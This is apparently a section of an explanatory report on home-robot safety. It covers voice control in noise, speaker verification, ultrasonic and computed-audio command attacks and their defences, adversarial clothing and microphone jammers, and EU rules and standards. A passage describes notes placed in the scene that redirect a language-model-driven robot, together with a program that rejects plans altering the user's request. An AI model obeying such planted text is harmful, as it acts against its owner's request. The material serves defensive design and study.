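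**Depth and touch.** A depth sensor measures shape, which ink doesn't change. In Iranmanesh and Liu's simulated home, the robot usually picked up the sticker itself, and a rule that a cup must be several centimetres tall would have rejected the flat paper. But a depth sensor can't distinguish a bottle of juice from a similarly shaped bottle of bleach. With touch sensing, the robot can also stop and report a problem if its gripper closes on nothing or lifts something much too light. This check works only after contact, when the hand may already have knocked over a glass.

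Limits on a robot's speed and force make a bump safer. If there is a half-second delay before it stops, a hand moving at 1 metre a second travels 50 centimetres, while one moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 12.5. The slower hand also has a sixteenth of the energy in a collision, since kinetic energy is ½*mv*². The limits have to be set in the motor controller, where the model can't override them. They do little about a knife, hot tea or the wrong medicine, which can injure somebody at low speed. The robot must either be banned from handling such objects or get a person's confirmation first.

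**Text as information.** A robot should use the word "bleach" on a bottle to decide what the bottle contains, but it should never follow instructions written on a note. Putting this rule in the model's prompt is a weak safeguard, because the same language model processes both the user's words and the note's. A separate program can enforce the rule more reliably. Before the model receives any image, the program records the action, object and destination from the user's request, much as *VoiceGuard* does. The model may then use text in the scene to find the object, but the program rejects any plan that changes any of the three entries.

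In the fruit-sorting experiment, this check would catch a note that sends the fruit to the red basket when the user has asked for the blue one, but it would not catch a false label. If somebody writes "sugar" on a jar of salt, a robot that brings the jar when asked for sugar has followed the request exactly. Only a second source of information, such as a record of where the owner keeps the sugar, could reveal the mistake.

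## What makes voice control reliable in noise and resistant to attack?

Extra microphones help a robot pick out speech because each one receives a different mixture of speech and noise, much as a second camera may show a side of a cup that has no sticker on it. Extra microphones don't stop a false command that arrives clearly, so the robot also needs checks on who is speaking and on the action it is about to take.

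### How several microphones favour one direction

Sound travels about 34 centimetres in a millisecond, so it reaches the microphones on a robot at slightly different times. For two microphones, the difference is

delay = *d* · cos *θ* / *c*

where *d* is the distance between them, *c* is the speed of sound (343 metres a second) and *θ* is the angle between the line through the microphones and the direction of the source. If the microphones are 10 centimetres apart, a voice from straight ahead reaches both at once, since *θ* is 90°. The sound of a tap directly to one side reaches the nearer microphone 0.29 milliseconds before the other.

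Beamforming shifts the recordings in time until the voice lines up, then averages them. The voice keeps its full strength, while sounds from other directions partly cancel. In the example, the tap's sound at 1,715 hertz is half a wave out of step between the microphones and cancels completely. At 343 hertz it is only a tenth of a wave out of step and averaging weakens it by 5%, so a small microphone array does little to reduce a low hum.

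If the noise at each microphone is independent, averaging the signals from *M* microphones improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 log₁₀ *M* decibels. Four microphones, the number on 1X's NEO, would gain 6 decibels, as much as halving the distance to the person speaking in open space.

A plain average can backfire if one microphone sits beside a motor. Suppose two microphones pick up the voice equally well, but the noise has a power of 1 at the first and 4 at the second. The average has a noise power of 1.25, so the first microphone alone would be better. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 bring the noise down to 0.8. A standard formula finds such weights for any number of microphones, separately at each frequency:

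*w* = Φ_B⁻¹ Φ_X *u* / trace(Φ_B⁻¹ Φ_X)

The matrix Φ_B holds the strength of the noise at each microphone and how closely the noise matches between each pair of microphones. Φ_X holds the same information for the speech, and *u* selects one microphone as a reference. The resulting weights make the noise as weak as possible while keeping the speech as the reference microphone received it.

In *Lend me an Ear*, Turcotte and Grondin used this filter for an arm that carries 16 microphones and moves some of them close to the speaker. They compared its word error rate with that of stationary or single-microphone equipment.

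| Equipment | −5 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Arm that moves its microphones closer | 17.4% | 7.4% |
| Square array in a fixed place | 36.1% | 10.5% |
| One directional microphone near the arm's hand | 40.4% | 11.4% |

Moving the arm closer to the speaker halved the errors in loud noise but made little difference in mild noise. The tests used industrial noises, such as a drill and a vacuum pump, and a loudspeaker with a printed face in place of a person. The arm also has to find the speaker before it can move closer. At −5 decibels, its estimate of the speaker's direction was within 15° in only 80% of recordings, and it had no fallback when the estimate was wrong.

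A household could put a separate microphone near the person speaking instead, but people may not recognise it. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes visitors to a robot in a church who mistook the microphone for a button. They tapped it or picked it up, which added loud handling noise and disrupted the beamforming, since beamforming depends on the exact position of each microphone.

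### Subtracting the robot's own noise

*Partially Adaptive Multichannel Joint Reduction of Ego-noise and Environmental Noise* (2023) explains that a robot's motors and joints can move only in certain ways, so their noise has a recognisable pattern. The robot can learn that pattern in advance.

Lagacé, Ferland and Grondin did this with a small wheeled robot and 16 microphones in *Ego-noise reduction of a mobile robot using noise spatial covariance matrix learning* (2023). They recorded 90 seconds of the robot driving around, cut the recording into half-second pieces and calculated Φ_B for each piece. When somebody speaks, the program finds the stored piece that best matches the current sound and uses its Φ_B in the formula above. A laptop processed each half-second of sound in 0.2 seconds, fast enough for live use.

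| Room | Robot's noise left in | Noise reduced | Speech without the robot's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small office | 62.6% | 30.9% | 11.1% |
| Large room | 90.3% | 35.5% | 14.9% |
| Hallway | 62.4% | 25.3% | 8.5% |

These word error rates come from a small version of Whisper. The signal-to-noise ratio improved by about 10 decibels, but the recogniser still got a quarter to a third of the words wrong. The team recorded the noise and the speech separately, mixed them afterwards, and calibrated the robot in each room. A robot that drives from tiles onto a carpet might need examples from both floors.

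A simpler measure is to stop the motors. Turcotte and Grondin found no motor noise in their recordings while the arm was still. Wake-word detectors can work in noise that makes longer speech unintelligible, so a robot could halt when it detects its name and then listen to the command without motor noise.

### When cleaning the sound makes recognition worse

A robot with one microphone can't compare arrival times. Its software can instead estimate how much of the sound is speech at each frequency and moment, and turn the rest down. This may make the audio more pleasant for a human listener but still harm speech recognition, because it can remove faint consonants along with the noise.

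*When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) tested one such program at EkaCare, an Indian health software company. The researchers took 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, added three kinds of noise at three levels each, and ran four recognisers with and without the program. The program raised the error rate in all 40 combinations, including those with no added noise. With hospital noise at 10 decibels, it raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%.

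Those four recognisers had less to gain from cleaning than older ones because modern training includes noise. Developers mix noise into clear recordings and keep the correct transcript, which trains the recogniser to write the same text with or without the noise. Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio also contained naturally noisy recordings. Without the cleaning program, Whisper's error rate was only about two percentage points higher when speech was 10 decibels louder than the hospital noise than when it was 50 decibels louder and the noise was barely noticeable. But Chondhekar and colleagues did not test a recogniser trained only on clean speech, so their results can't show how much of this robustness comes from training with noise.

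They also tested only one cleaning program, with noise at least 10 decibels quieter than the speech. In an older test mentioned in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026), a different single-microphone method cut the word error rate by over 30% of its original value. Filters that combine several microphones are less likely to damage speech, but Turcotte and Grondin's filter also made several transcripts worse. A maker has to test the cleaning with the recogniser it will use, and should also check whether the device's operating system applies noise suppression by default.

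### Helping with accents and unusual voices

Developers can reduce errors on an accent by collecting more recordings of it or by using the existing ones more often in training. If an accent makes up 2% of the recordings and those are used ten times as often, they become 17% of the training examples. The drawback is that the recogniser then learns the same few voices very well.

The Hamburg study of 2025 gives only weak support for training on varied voices. The three recognisers trained on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many volunteers, did better than Whisper on accented speech, but the test also included Common Voice recordings. Ginjala and colleagues' 2026 results show that a lower overall error rate doesn't guarantee a smaller relative gap between groups.

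A maker can also adapt a recogniser to the people in one home by having them read sentences aloud and training it a little further on the recordings. The nearest evidence concerns speech impairments. In *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025), further training on impaired and typical speech greatly improved Whisper's recognition of impaired speakers. Its recognition of typical speakers became substantially worse on one of the two collections of recordings and stayed about the same on the other. Adapting a recogniser to a grandfather who has had a stroke might therefore make it worse for his granddaughter. Separate settings for each person would avoid this, as long as the robot can tell who is speaking. In the same study, cleaning the sound first brought no general benefit once Whisper had been adapted.

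The third option is to accept only a short list of commands. In the formula P(*A* | *W*) · P(*W*), this sets P(*W*) to zero for every other sentence. If somebody says "dock" with an accent, the sound might fit "dog" with a score of 0.5 and "dock" with 0.3, so an unrestricted recogniser may write "dog". If the list contains only "dock", "stop" and "kitchen", and "stop" scores 0.05 and "kitchen" 0.01, the recogniser will choose "dock".

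A program that picks the best match from a limited set of commands would pick one even if the speaker were talking about the dog. It therefore also needs a minimum score, below which it does nothing, and that minimum may cause it to reject commands spoken in an unfamiliar accent. The Soma cube arm from 2025 and the *VoiceGuard* wheelchair from 2026 both accept only a limited set of functions, but neither study compared accents.

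### Recognition on the robot or in the cloud

A cheap processor inside the robot can recognize a short list of commands. Free conversation usually needs a larger model, which many makers run on a remote server. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's Astro and the home robot Temi both use Alexa's cloud service.

| | On the robot | In the cloud | Both |
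|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Limited by the robot's processor | Access to larger, frequently updated models | Depends on where the command goes |
| Delay | Short and predictable | Varies with the network | Short for routine commands |
| Privacy | Sound can stay in the home | Sound leaves the home | In between |
| Without internet | Works | Fails | Basic commands work |

The comparison is qualitative. Sheng Li and colleagues note that published results are hard to compare because the hardware, noise and tasks differ. A very small model can be much less accurate, as Whisper tiny's results in Saini and colleagues' noisiest condition suggest. But larger models aren't always more accurate, since Whisper large-v3 did worse on Indian accents than two smaller versions.

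A home robot works best when it processes some speech itself and some in the cloud. It has to recognize "stop" without the cloud, because its arm would keep moving during any network delay. Open-ended questions can go to the cloud. For privacy, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* recommends transcribing speech on the device where possible and sending only the text or a summary, as well as showing visibly whether the microphone is on. A transcript can still reveal an illness or a family quarrel, and a false activation may send a transcript that nobody meant to share.

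### Checking for the right person and a live voice

Speaker verification turns a voice into a vector, much as CLIP does with an image, and compares it with one stored when the owner set up the robot. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the robot accepts the speaker. This stops most visitors who simply talk to the robot, but the tabletop attack by Chao Liu and colleagues used a cloned voice to get past such checks on phones.

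Tests for live speech look for signs that a person is producing the sound at that moment. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *METAGUARDIAN*, list several:

- A radar called VocalPrint measures the vibrations of the speaker's throat.
- A microphone worn on the throat confirms that the wearer is talking.
- A program compares the sound field around the device with that of a human mouth.

The first two have reported success rates above 90%, but they need extra hardware. A robot already has a camera and could check whether somebody's lips move in time with the words. That would reject commands played through a loudspeaker, but also commands an owner calls out from the bathroom.

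Another defence, MVP-EARS, gives the same recording to several recognisers and raises an alarm if their transcripts disagree, because audio computed to fool one recogniser often doesn't fool the others. An unfamiliar accent can also make the transcripts disagree, causing a false alarm.

### A filter for ultrasound

Ning and colleagues' own defence is MetaGuardian, a small 3D-printed resin cover for a microphone. It has no electronics and needs no change to the device's software, so people could also use it on products whose software they can't modify.

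One part contains cavities that absorb ultrasound before it reaches the microphone circuit, where it could turn into a command. Each cavity responds most strongly at the frequency

*f* = *c* / (4(*h* + *r*))

where *h* is its depth and *r* is the radius of its opening. For 25 kilohertz, the two must add up to 3.4 millimetres. One cavity covers a band only 1 to 2 kilohertz wide, so the whole range from 16 to 40 kilohertz would take about 13. By placing cavities 0.1 millimetres apart, so that they influence each other, the team managed with three.

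A second part, a coiled channel that strongly amplifies frequencies between 2 and 4 kilohertz, is designed to counter audible sounds computed to mislead a speech recogniser. The amplification distorts the fine detail these sounds depend on, but ordinary speech should remain recognisable.

The team tested five phones and four smart speakers in a quiet laboratory, with 30 attempts for each attack. MetaGuardian blocked every attempt at the distances where the attacks normally work, though 30 blocked attempts out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. At half a metre, it still blocked more than 93% of ultrasonic attacks, and at 10 centimetres more than 97% of attacks with computed audio. For lasers, the team checked only that the resin blocked a laser pointer's light.

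All the normal commands worked with the microphone covered, whether spoken by 20 volunteers or by a synthetic voice. These were simple requests such as "play music", and Ning and colleagues did not report results by accent or test normal commands in loud noise. A robot would need a cover on every microphone, and they did not test whether it could still tell a speaker's direction through the covers. They acknowledge that attackers could get around the fixed filter by switching between frequencies, and that the filter may interfere with functions that use the microphone to detect ultrasound, such as gesture recognition.

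### A signal that blocks inaudible commands

The defence in *SUAD* continuously plays inaudible ultrasound from the device's own loudspeaker to block ultrasonic commands. If such a command arrives, the microphone circuit mixes the two signals, and the result no longer resembles the command.

Chao Liu and colleagues couldn't know when an attack would begin or which frequency it would use, so they varied both at random while computing the defensive signal, just as designers of printed patches vary angle and distance. In tests on phones with the attacker 50 centimetres away, the signal blocked more than 98% of three kinds of ultrasonic attack across the frequencies and delays they tried. They also played normal wake-up commands 100 times, and the signal did not interfere with them.

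The loudspeaker must be close to the microphone and able to produce ultrasound. A robot with microphones in its head and a loudspeaker in its chest may not meet these requirements. The signal also has to stay on all the time, and many dogs and cats can hear sounds that people cannot.

Neither defence stops the simplest attack, which is playing a recording of "open the door" at normal volume. The recording sounds like ordinary speech, so a filter that blocked it would also block the owner.

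### Whom strict checks keep out

A stricter threshold for accepting a voice as the owner's keeps out more imitators but also rejects the owner more often. In an invented example, similarity scores average 0.80 for the healthy owner, 0.70 for the owner with a bad cold and 0.60 for an imitation, each with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Threshold | Healthy owner rejected | Owner with a cold rejected | Imitation accepted |
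|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.60 | almost never | 2% | 50% |

No threshold serves all three cases well. The first threshold looks excellent in a test with healthy volunteers, but it locks out the owner half the time on the days when they most need help. Age or a stroke can permanently change the owner's voice after the robot is set up. People whose accents are rare in the training data may also get less reliable scores.

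Each added check can reject genuine commands. If the system correctly recognises 80% of someone's commands, and the speaker check and the live-speech check each accept 90%, only about 65% get through all three, assuming the failures are independent. The recognition rate may be lower for older people. According to the aged-care review, speech recognition still performs worse for them in noisy homes, especially when their speech is monotone or hesitant.

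A robot should be stricter about accepting some commands than others. Anyone in the room should be able to stop it, but very few people should be able to make it unlock the front door.

### Confirmation according to risk

The aged-care review recommends explicit confirmation for safety-critical and irreversible actions, and short, unambiguous words such as "yes", "no" and "stop". To apply this, a maker could grade commands by how serious a mistake would be.

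| Command | What the robot does first | Whose voice counts |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | Nothing: it halts at once | Anybody's |
| "Bring me the cup" | Repeats the request and waits for "yes" | Anybody the household allows |
| "Open the front door" or "turn on the oven" | Waits for approval through a second channel | An authorised person's, plus the approval |

A home robot should obey even a doubtful "stop", including one from the television, because a false stop usually wastes a few seconds, while a delayed one can injure somebody. It must halt safely, without dropping a hot pan or letting a person who is leaning on it fall. It should start again only on a new command, so that a second misheard word can't undo the stop.

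**Ordinary requests.** *VoiceGuard* mishandled 5 of 60 commands. If each error wasted a minute, the average loss would be 5 seconds per command, so a three-second confirmation question would be worth asking. The question has to name the action and the object ("Turn off the lamp?" rather than "Shall I do that?") so that the owner can tell if the robot misheard "on". If the robot mishears one request in 12, and mistakes "no" for "yes" one time in 50, it would act on a misheard request about once in 600 requests, provided the owner always notices the error. The robot can pause music without asking, because even this question would be a nuisance.

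For commands that open doors or control heat, the robot must get approval by some means other than speech, such as a button on the robot or an unlocked phone that displays "Open the front door?" Spoken confirmation offers little protection because an attacker can play "yes" as easily as the command. A spoken code is also weak, because somebody could record it and play it back. The approval should expire within seconds and apply only to the action shown.

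The review also suggests letting people hold a button while they give a critical command. This keeps out the television and most stray conversation, but not an attacker who plays a command while the owner is speaking. For somebody who can't use their hands, the second channel could be a large switch, a head-operated control or a carer's approval. Without such an alternative, the safeguard against false commands would also prevent the user of *VoiceGuard*'s wheelchair from opening their own door.

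### When the robot still doesn't understand

If a command fails, the review recommends a prompt on a screen, then another try, before the robot calls a person. But asking again is quicker than using a screen, so a robot that is unsure which object its owner wants might first ask them to repeat the request. If that fails, it could show large pictures of a cup, a bottle and a bowl to choose from. If the owner can't see or reach the screen, it would contact a carer.

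One retry is usually enough. If 30% of a person's commands fail by chance, two attempts in a row fail 9% of the time. But if the recogniser can't handle the person's pronunciation of "cup", the second attempt will probably fail for the same reason. A retry helps most when the cause was a passing noise, or when the robot has moved closer or switched off its motors before the second attempt.

The last step is harder to provide in a private home than in a care home, which usually has staff in the building. Somebody living alone may depend on relatives who visit only occasionally. The maker therefore must let the household name contacts, and must decide what the robot does if none of them answers. If the robot is unsure about a request to switch on the oven, it should leave the oven off. After a call for help, it should keep trying other contacts, because doing nothing could be the most dangerous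 response.

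## Can people use stickers or noise to protect themselves from a robot?

A visitor may not want a host's robot to film them, listen to them or come close, but usually can't change its settings. They could instead wear a patterned shirt or use a jamming device without needing anyone's permission. Both have worked in tests, but they can also disable the functions that keep a robot from hurting people.

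### Clothes that hide people from detectors

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys and colleagues (2019) computed a patch that lowers a detector's chance of finding a person. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that the patch, printed on paper, hid people from a YOLO detector. A sheet of paper faces only one way, while later designs cover the wearer's clothes.

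The camouflage suit in *AdvTiles* (2026) had an attack success rate above 90% at most angles around the wearer. The rate for AdvCaT, an earlier design, varied widely with the angle. Ordinary camouflage is also a busy print but had almost no effect, so the computed pattern caused the result.

Adversarial clothes can also defeat many defences against patches. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, found that simply enlarging a patch could make such defences fail. In physical tests, a single set of clothes had an attack success rate of 96.06% against an undefended detector, Faster R-CNN, and more than 64.84% against nine defended versions of it.

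These results depend heavily on the detector, and a visitor rarely knows which one a robot uses. *VFACamou* (2026) compares older patterns on eight detectors. One pattern, AdvYolo, had an attack score of 47.78 on YOLOv8 but 0.12 on YOLOv9. A software update that replaces the detector could therefore affect how well a patterned shirt works.

Even a high success rate may not give the wearer what they want. *VFACamou* counts success frame by frame:

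attack success rate = 1 − frames in which the detector finds the person / all frames

Suppose a shirt hides its wearer from a robot's detector in 90% of frames, and the camera takes 30 frames a second. The detector still finds the person about three times a second. If one detection is enough to start a recording, the shirt offers almost no privacy. But if the collision software filters out false alarms by requiring three detections in a row, it would take an average of 37 seconds to register the person, assuming independent frames. The shirt could therefore fail to prevent the recording and still make a collision more likely.

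A person whose shirt hides them from a detector still appears in the camera's image. The camera can store that image, and remote operators, such as the 1X employees who steer NEO through difficult tasks, would see the person.

### When the robot takes a person for furniture

If a shirt makes a robot with depth sensors mistake the wearer for a chair, the robot may still detect that something is in its way. But it may move its arm more slowly near people than near furniture, so the arm could hit the wearer at full speed.

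The pattern on a shirt can stop working if the shirt fades in the wash or the robot uses a detector the pattern wasn't designed to fool. The wearer wouldn't know, because they can't see the detector's output. Testing the shirt by walking towards the robot would be dangerous, because if the pattern works, the robot might not stop.

### Ultrasonic microphone jammers

Like an inaudible command, a jammer relies on squaring in microphone circuits, but it sends random noise instead of words. People hear little or nothing, but the microphone records the noise over their speech.

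In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) tested a $750 commercial jammer and a bracelet jammer of their own. They played recorded sentences through a loudspeaker at conversational volume and recorded them with smartphones. They ran five speech recognisers on the smartphone recordings and kept the best result.

| Jammer | Situation | Word error rate |
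|---|---|---|
| None | | About 30% |
| Commercial, 1 metre away | Aimed at the phone | Almost 100% |
| Commercial, 1 metre away | More than 50° off target | 30–40% |
| Bracelet, 0.8 to 1 metre away | Wearer sitting | 75–100% |
| Bracelet, within 0.8 metres | Wearer walking | Over 70% |
| Two bracelets | Two people sitting together | Over 90% |

The commercial jammer sends a narrow beam, so its owner has to know where the microphone is. It also has blind spots where the waves from its emitters partly cancel, and turning it by 2° could change the signal by 5 to 10 decibels. The bracelet sends ultrasound in all directions, and the wearer's gestures keep moving the blind spots. Six people wore it in the main tests.

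A robot across the room is harder to jam. In open space, if somebody wearing a jammer moves from 1 metre to 4 metres away, their speech is 12 decibels weaker when it reaches the robot. The ultrasound also weakens by at least 12 decibels, but the noise it creates in the microphone depends on the square of its pressure, so that noise falls by at least 24 decibels. The robot's signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by at least 12 decibels.

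Covering the microphone can also weaken the jamming. A T-shirt made little difference, but a plastic case or cardboard box reduced the effect considerably and also muffled the speech. An ultrasound filter such as MetaGuardian would probably work better. A maker that installs one to block inaudible commands may unintentionally block jammers too.

In these 2019 tests, the recognisers got 30% of words wrong even without jamming, and newer ones may recover more of the speech. The wearer can't hear whether the jammer is working.

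A jammer that works keeps a robot from hearing "stop" as well as private conversation. A detector trained on that one word might still catch it, but the study didn't test one. Someone else in the room may need to say "stop" without knowing about the jammer. Yuxin Chen and colleagues also warn that a jammer can't be limited to particular devices and could disrupt hearing aids and personal emergency alarms.

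### Switches, covers and doors

Simpler means are easier to check, although each leaves something unprotected.

| Means | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Halts the robot's movement | Cameras and microphones may stay on |
| Power switch | Ends both movement and recording | An arm may sag or drop its load, and a walking robot may fall |
| Camera cover | Blocks the view | The robot can't see people with that camera, and its microphones still work |
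| Hardware microphone switch | Disconnects the microphones | The robot can't hear "stop" |
| Closed door | Keeps the robot out of a room | Sound passes through, and a robot with hands may be able to open it |
| No-go zone in an app | Tells the robot where not to drive | It depends on the robot's map, and the cameras can see into the zone |

A visitor who wants privacy should ask the owner to switch the robot off or leave it behind a closed door. Anyone who covers a camera should stop the robot first, because a moving robot with a covered camera may fail to detect people, just like one fooled by an adversarial shirt. A mute setting in an app is weaker than a hardware switch, since faulty or compromised software could turn the microphones back on.

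In an emergency, the stop button is the best choice if somebody can reach it. A person pinned against a wall by the robot may not be able to, which is the main reason to have a spoken stop command too.

### How much can a test of spoken stops prove?

In the 2025 robot-arm study *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, three participants each spoke 30 commands. The mean word accuracy was 0.979. The paper lists results for 29 of the commands, or 87 attempts. Ten of those attempts contained at least one wrong word, so about 89% were recognized without error.

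The system may have got every word of the missing thirtieth command wrong for the third participant. That would give exactly the reported average of 0.9518, though an arithmetic slip could also explain it.

According to the listed results, each of the three participants said "stop" once, and the system recognised it every time. With only three attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as about 30%. To show with 95% confidence that a spoken stop fails less than once in 100 attempts, a maker would need about 300 successes in a row, with a separate series for each condition that matters, such as a loud motor or a weak voice. The study reports neither the noise level nor the participants' accents, so it can't show how well the stop would work for other people in a noisy kitchen.

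The delay is a problem even when recognition works. The arm took an average of 1.41 seconds to stop after the spoken command. A hand moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel about 35 centimetres in that time. The system used a remote transcription service, which probably added to the delay. With *VoiceGuard*'s local detector, which has a median delay of 210 milliseconds, the hand would travel only about 5 centimetres.

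### What European law requires of makers

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires machines to have a control that brings them safely to a complete stop and overrides the start controls. Most machines also need an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must only allow the machine to be restarted, not restart it.

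A spoken stop command is unlikely to meet these rules by itself, because noise can keep it from working. The robot arm in the 2025 study also resumes when somebody says "okay", a word people might easily say just after an accident.

Several other requirements in the Machinery Regulation bear on stickers and switches:

- A loss of power or of the network connection must not create a hazard, and the machine must not drop what it is holding.
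- Makers must protect safety-critical software against accidental or deliberate corruption.
- Where the risks call for it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties".

A published sticker attack is arguably foreseeable, but the maker carries out the risk assessment and may disagree. The regulation also has special assessment procedures for devices that detect people and for safety functions based on "self-evolving" machine learning. A model that stays fixed after sale may not count as self-evolving.

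The regulation may not cover some home robots at all. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum probably fits that description. It is less clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry and carries cups counts as a household appliance.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including connected robots. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Under the timetable in Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024), makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must also support their products for at least five years, according to DataGuidance's news summary *EU* (2024).

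That support matters to a household because a home robot may last longer than its maker wants to support it. But the Act covers cybersecurity, not the placement of stop buttons, and it is unclear whether a poster that confuses a camera counts as a vulnerability.

### The safety standard for personal care robots

ISO 13482 is a voluntary international standard for robot makers. The current edition dates from 2014. According to a consumer brochure by BSI, the British standards body, makers that comply should assess risks such as navigation errors and wrong autonomous decisions, and clearly mark all switches and controls. In June 2026, ISO still listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval. The draft covers service robots for personal and professional use, but not industrial or medical robots, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/FDIS 13482*.

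Neither EU regulation prescribes a test with adversarial patches, background noise or unfamiliar accents, and the new ISO edition probably doesn't either. The draft that ISO (2024) put to a vote has general safety clauses on autonomous decisions, environmental conditions and navigation, each with a part on verification. None of the headings in that group mentions patches or speech, and the one on noise concerns the sound a robot makes.

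Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, makes a broader criticism in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He says the revision recognises hazards such as wrong autonomous decisions but lacks binding criteria and test methods for hazards that arise between people and robots. He adds that older adults, often the intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. Their voices and movements may therefore have little influence on what counts as a normal user.

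A separate standard for household robots, EN IEC 62849:2026, contains more practical tests. iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026) reports that it adds methods for measuring obstacle avoidance and the effect of environmental factors. A maker could extend these tests to include a visitor in a patterned shirt or somebody calling "stop" over a running tap. But the standard only describes how to measure performance, so a robot that performed badly would not fail it.
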